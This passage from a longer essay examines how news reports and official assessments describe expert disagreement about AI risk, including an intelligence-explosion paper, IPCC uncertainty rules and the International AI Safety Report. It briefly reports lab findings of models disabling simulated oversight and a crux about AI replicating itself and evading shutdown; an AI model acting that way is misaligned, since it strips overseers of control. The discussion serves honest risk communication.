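On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and the news coverage contained several of these errors. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

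The process they have in mind is a loop in which AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, the successors are better researchers, and so on. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends partly on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after full automation. At exactly 1 it continues at the same pace, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

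Other things could get in the way, and the paper assesses them one by one:

| Possible obstacle | Assessment by Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Discoveries become harder to make | Probably would not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Experiments need too much computing power | Mixed evidence |
| Training data runs short | Depends on the subject, with less of a problem where AI can test its own work quickly |
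| Some tasks resist automation | Need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, on indirect evidence |
| Some steps, such as long training runs, take time | No direct evidence |

Overall, the authors judge that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". They write that much uncertainty remains.

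Some coverage emphasised the uncertainty. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, said, citing Axios, that limits on hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The authors do list all three as obstacles, but InfoCom's sentence omits their view that the evidence on diminishing returns points the other way.

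Other coverage emphasised how close the turning point was. In South Korea, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, wrote that AI was rapidly approaching the ability to build better AI by itself, and that the researchers expected that most complex, months-long research projects could be automated within two years. The paper gives a similar date, mid-2028, but attributes it to "some tentative extrapolations". The article presented these extrapolations as the considered view of 22 researchers.

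The headline of a second Korean report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026), translates roughly as "if intelligence explodes, humanity perishes". The article itself calls this an extreme case, as the paper does. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion could make people lose control of AI, and that a loss of control could lead to various catastrophes, the most extreme being extinction. Even if a reader gave a 50 per cent chance to an explosion causing a loss of control, and the same chance to a loss of control causing extinction, an explosion would lead to extinction this way only one time in four.

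The English headlines were more careful, with one subtle exception. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that automating AI research "could trigger" an intelligence explosion, as the paper claims. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, attached the same quotation to a different condition. In the paper, the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins. But AI has already begun to contribute to its own improvement. Anthropic reports that its systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. A reader of Olson's headline could conclude that the window was already closing.

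An accurate summary would include both the claims and their limits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible and that AI's contribution to research is probably nearing the level that could start one, but their evidence is preliminary, and they have almost no evidence on some obstacles.

The reports also gave readers little help in placing the paper within the wider argument. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* mentioned that Yann LeCun, often called the third "godfather" of modern AI alongside Hinton and Bengio, had not taken part in writing it. This invites readers to count two godfathers against one, although not helping to write a paper is different from objecting to it. Naam, Garicano and Imas have raised objections, the most important of which concerns diminishing returns. Both sides accept that discoveries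 in AI get harder to make, but they disagree about whether a growing workforce of AI researchers can more than make up for it. A reporter looking for a second opinion could have asked any of the three whether *r* is above 1.

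## How can a report show which kind of disagreement it has found?

Official bodies have more time and space than newsrooms, and at least one has set rules for describing what experts do and don't know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, first gave its authors such guidance around 2000. When the IPCC (2010) revised the rules, one concern was that common terms mean different things in different disciplines and languages.

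### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to rate each key finding on two scales. Evidence is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement is low, medium or high. What the authors may report next depends on both ratings:

| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
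|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | Confidence or a probability |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It rises with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for combining them, so two teams could reach different confidence levels from the same two ratings.

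The IPCC also separates confidence from probability, which has its own set of terms. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "about as likely as not" means 33 to 66 per cent. An author can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use that phrase when they don't know the probability. The expert on the first panel who wrote 50 because she had no idea was making this mistake, but her form had no other option. An IPCC author could report limited evidence and low agreement without giving a number.

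Authors have found the scales hard to apply. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's previous assessment and found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence or were too vague to refute. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the new guidance was meant to separate the scales more clearly and get authors to use them consistently. Jebeile and Drouet (2014) still thought it difficult to combine such different kinds of uncertainty in one report. For *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), Scott Janzwood interviewed lead authors of two later IPCC reports and found that confusion about the scales persisted.

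Mastrandrea and colleagues never define agreement, which is part of the difficulty. One team could take it to mean that published results match, and another that most of their colleagues hold the same view.

Even a team that settled on the second meaning could not use the scale to show what kind of disagreement it had found. The three panels that gave the same ten answers would all be rated "low agreement", although only one of them had argued. Darwin and Hooker were arguing in earnest, but they would probably be rated "medium" or "high" because both leaned towards the same theory. On AI catastrophe, a team would presumably choose "low agreement" and "limited evidence", which is fair but would also fit a question nobody had debated.

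Other parts of the guidance would help more. Authors should decide early which topics need a description of the range of views and which need a single collective finding, and agree on a balanced process before any particular argument begins. Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, each member might write down an assessment before the discussion starts. Authors also have to give a traceable account explaining how they judged the evidence and the agreement. That would be a natural place to record who has answered whom, though this isn't part of the guidance.

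### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of reports that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises research published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

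One of their main statements is that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly plateau, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and that there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. The four possibilities come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which pairs each with a historical precedent. It compares a plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, and acceleration to DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020.

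The OECD scenarios are useful because an official can check a policy against each one. But "little expert consensus" could mean that experts are divided into camps, each sure of its own scenario, or that most experts think any of the four could happen. Bengio and colleagues don't say which they mean, but the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel can distinguish between these two cases.

The table shows how Bengio and colleagues treat this disagreement and eight others.

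| What experts disagree about | Are the positions stated? | Are reasons given? | Are both sides cited? | What would decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path of progress to 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: lists indicators to watch |
| Whether reasoning skills will extend beyond mathematics and programming | Only as a question | No | No | Tests in fields such as law and science |
| Whether automated research will greatly speed up AI | As two groups' probabilities | Yes, but not by group | One study covers both | Partly: lists what is unknown |
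| Whether adoption will keep lagging behind capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| What counts as harmful manipulation | No | No | Works cited, but not by side | Not stated |
| Whether AI mainly helps novices or experts to build weapons | Yes | Briefly | One work covers the debate | Partly: calls for larger studies |
| Whether security measures can stop people secretly tampering with AI systems | Yes | Briefly | Yes, with one work cited for both | Not stated |
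| Whether people could lose control of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated, though missing evidence is listed |
| How far AI will reduce jobs and wages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: names the assumptions that divide economists |

The passage on jobs is among the most helpful. Some economists expect modest effects, while others expect much lower wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the difference to two questions on which an official can look for evidence: whether AI will eventually do nearly everything more cheaply than people, and whether it will create new kinds of work.

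The passage on automated research gives numbers but is harder to interpret. Participants in a pilot study estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues add that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They must mean the superforecasters, because the experts' median was already 20. They give no figure for the experts in those scenarios, so a reader can't tell whether the two groups disagree about how soon such systems will exist or about what would happen next.

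Loss of control is the subject closest to AI catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible. They cite six works for the first view and four for the second, but don't present these numbers as a poll. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

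That is a good start on finding the cruxes, but the second group holds two different positions. Some members think AI systems will never have the abilities needed to escape control. Others think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. A very capable system that misbehaved and got caught would refute the first position and support the second. The laboratory evidence in the same chapter is also ambiguous. Models told to achieve a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight, which worries one side. But such attempts usually fail in basic ways or are detected, which may reassure part of the other side.

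None of the nine passages describes an exchange between people who disagree. The one about weapons mentions an "ongoing debate" but not who has replied to whom. Readers therefore learn that several positions exist, and often why people hold them, but not whether anyone has tried to answer the other side's reasons.

Claims of agreement need the same care. Bengio and colleagues list tasks that "most experts agree" AI can perform, such as writing code for narrow problems, and tasks that they agree it cannot, such as running a project of several days alone. They don't say which experts they mean or how many were asked.

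### Disagreement among the contributors

The people who produce such a report also disagree with one another. In the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition says more mildly that contributors "differ on some points", and neither statement lists the disagreements.

The 2026 edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. Reviewers send comments, which the writers take up "where appropriate". The writers describe this process without mentioning any way for an outsider to learn which objections they turned down.

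This matters because some contributors have taken part in the public argument. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a p(doom), and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks nobody can justify one, are both senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. If they discussed their disagreement while preparing the report, a record of that discussion would have been more informative than another statement that experts disagree.

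There are good reasons for discretion. An adviser nominated by a government may speak more freely when nobody will quote her, and a critic may be willing to help with a document if he isn't presented as endorsing it. Signed notes of dissent could be voluntary, as they are for judges in many courts. The editors could also collect private estimates before the discussion starts, as the IPCC suggests, and then publish the distribution without names. The contributors are not a representative sample of researchers, but readers would at least know how divided the authors were.

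### Asking thousands of scientists one question

Another approach is to survey scientists directly instead of convening a committee. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, and colleagues tested a quick way to do this in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (2024). In June 2023, coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed scientists at their own institution a single statement: science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. Recipients chose one of five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, which was supposed to take about ten seconds. Of the 20,085 people invited, 6,807 (34 per cent) replied, more than double the response rate AI Impacts got the same year with a longer survey.

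Counting the people who agree reduces the five answers to a yes-or-no measure. The result is easy to understand, and an organiser can repeat the question every year and compare disciplines or countries. A poll can also reveal agreement that doesn't appear in journals. For example, a congressional aide could have learned within days, from a one-line poll of physicists in Joseph Weber's field, that almost all of them had rejected his claims.

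Brevity gets people to answer, but their answers leave out most of what they think. Someone who rejects the statement about Covid-19 might doubt that a virus causes it, or might accept that it does but want stronger proof before calling it beyond reasonable doubt. Most scientists at a university are not virologists, so many who agree are relying on the same few specialists. Like the followers in Goldman's argument, they may add little independent evidence.

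The method would be weaker still on AI risk. People who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent and at 50 per cent could both agree that AI "could cause human extinction". A statement with a threshold, such as "the chance is at least 10 per cent", would separate them, but it would not separate people who put the chance at 10 per cent from those who put it at 90 per cent.

Short polls about a claim could be more useful if organisers also asked researchers whether they think specialists still treat the question as undecided, and whether they have read a serious reply to their own view. If most said the question was still treated as undecided but had not read such a reply, the organisers would have found a spread of opinion that nobody had properly examined. If most said it was no longer treated as undecided, the argument might be over, and the organisers could ask how it ended.

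### Seven things to report

These examples suggest a short standard for anyone who writes that experts disagree about AI risk.

1. **Question and population.** Print the question as respondents saw it, including any deadline or condition. Say who received it, when, and how the organisers chose them.
2. **Distribution.** Give the share of answers in several bands, as well as any median or mean.
3. **Non-response.** Say how many people did not reply and how many refused to give a number. Estimate how far a plausible bias could move the result.
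4. **Positions and reasons.** State each main position with the best argument for it, in words its supporters would accept.
5. **Exchange.** Say who has answered whom, where, and when the latest reply appeared. If nobody has replied, say that.
6. **Cruxes.** Name the findings that would change people's minds, and say whose minds and by how much.
7. **State of the argument.** Say whether specialists still treat the question as open. If they don't, say how the argument ended and when anyone last checked the evidence.

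Readers can use the exact question to identify disagreements that are only about words. The record of exchange lets them distinguish a controversy from a spread of opinion, and the cruxes help them distinguish a controversy from a dispute. Reports based on published research, such as the one by Bengio and colleagues, often have no survey. Such a report can leave out the second and third items, but it should then state that it does not measure how many experts hold each view.

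### One sentence, rewritten

Consider a sentence that could appear in almost any briefing:

> Experts are divided over AI, with most putting the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent.

The number presumably comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. Rewritten to the standard, the sentence becomes a paragraph:

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had published at six AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. About one in ten of those invited responded. Of the 1,489 who answered one of three versions of the question, 49 per cent put the chance below 10 per cent, 25 per cent put it between 10 and 25, and 26 per cent put it at 25 or higher. People who expect danger argue that nobody knows how to give very capable systems safe goals, and that competition makes companies careless. Sceptics argue that killing everyone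 would be extremely hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong. The survey did not ask respondents to reply to each other, but other researchers and forecasters have argued about these reasons for years, and members of two opposing camps published a joint statement in November 2025. In a 2023 study of 22 people, the question expected to bring the most pairs of opponents closer was whether testers would find by 2030 that AI systems could replicate themselves and evade shutdown. The answer was expected to remove only about 5 per cent of a typical pair's disagreement. Whether AI could cause such a catastrophe is still an open controversy, but few people argue for one exact probability over another.

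The band "between 10 and 25" includes answers of exactly 10 but not exactly 25. A full report would include a note on this and on how the three versions differed.

The new version is many times longer than the original 17-word sentence. Someone who read only the original might commission another survey in the hope of a firmer number, while someone who read the longer version might ask what else, besides that test result, would change people's minds.

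### Would a minister read it?

Probably not all of it. An official with forty items to read before a meeting will look for one line, and if the author doesn't write it, an assistant will. It is safer for the author to supply a short version:

About half of the AI researchers who answered a 2024 survey put the chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. A tenth of those invited responded. Specialists still disagree over whether AI could cause such an outcome.

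This shorter version leaves out the reasons and the cruxes, but it doesn't claim that most experts chose 10 per cent, and it separates the survey result from the argument. The full paragraph can go in the body of the report and the calculations in an annex. The IPCC similarly puts a few standard terms beside each finding and the traceable account in the chapter.

Authors could also add the kind of disagreement to the IPCC's ratings, for instance "limited evidence, low agreement, live controversy" or "limited evidence, low agreement, views not yet compared". Officials might quote such labels without reading the explanation, and interested parties would lobby for the label that suited them. These risks are a reason to print the date and the record of exchange next to the label.

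Length is a weaker objection for a document like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues devote about eight pages to loss of control, and describing who has answered whom would take perhaps half a page.

### Who chooses the main positions?

The fourth item on the list is the most open to bias. An author who considers a view foolish can omit it, state it weakly or merge it with a similar one, usually without noticing. Bengio and colleagues, for example, merged the two kinds of sceptic.

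The same problem already exists in surveys, where someone has to choose the wording and whom to invite, and in literature reviews, where someone has to decide which papers are relevant. Before drafting, a report's writers could publish their rule for including positions so that others can challenge it. They might include any view that at least a tenth of the surveyed specialists hold, as well as any view that supporters of another position have answered in print. The second condition protects small groups with good arguments, since a view that its opponents keep answering is part of the controversy even if few people hold it.

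Supporters of each position should then check the summary. Authors could also ask each group to summarise the other's case, as the organisers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration did, and let the other group correct it. If a group still objects to the final wording, authors can include its objection beside the summary.

No rule of this kind would have included the ecologists in 1975, because they had not yet raised their objections to genetically modified organisms. Authors can reduce the risk of such omissions by inviting comments from neighbouring fields before finishing, and by listing the positions they considered and left out, with a reason for each. They will still make some bad choices, but readers who know what was excluded can ask for it to be included.
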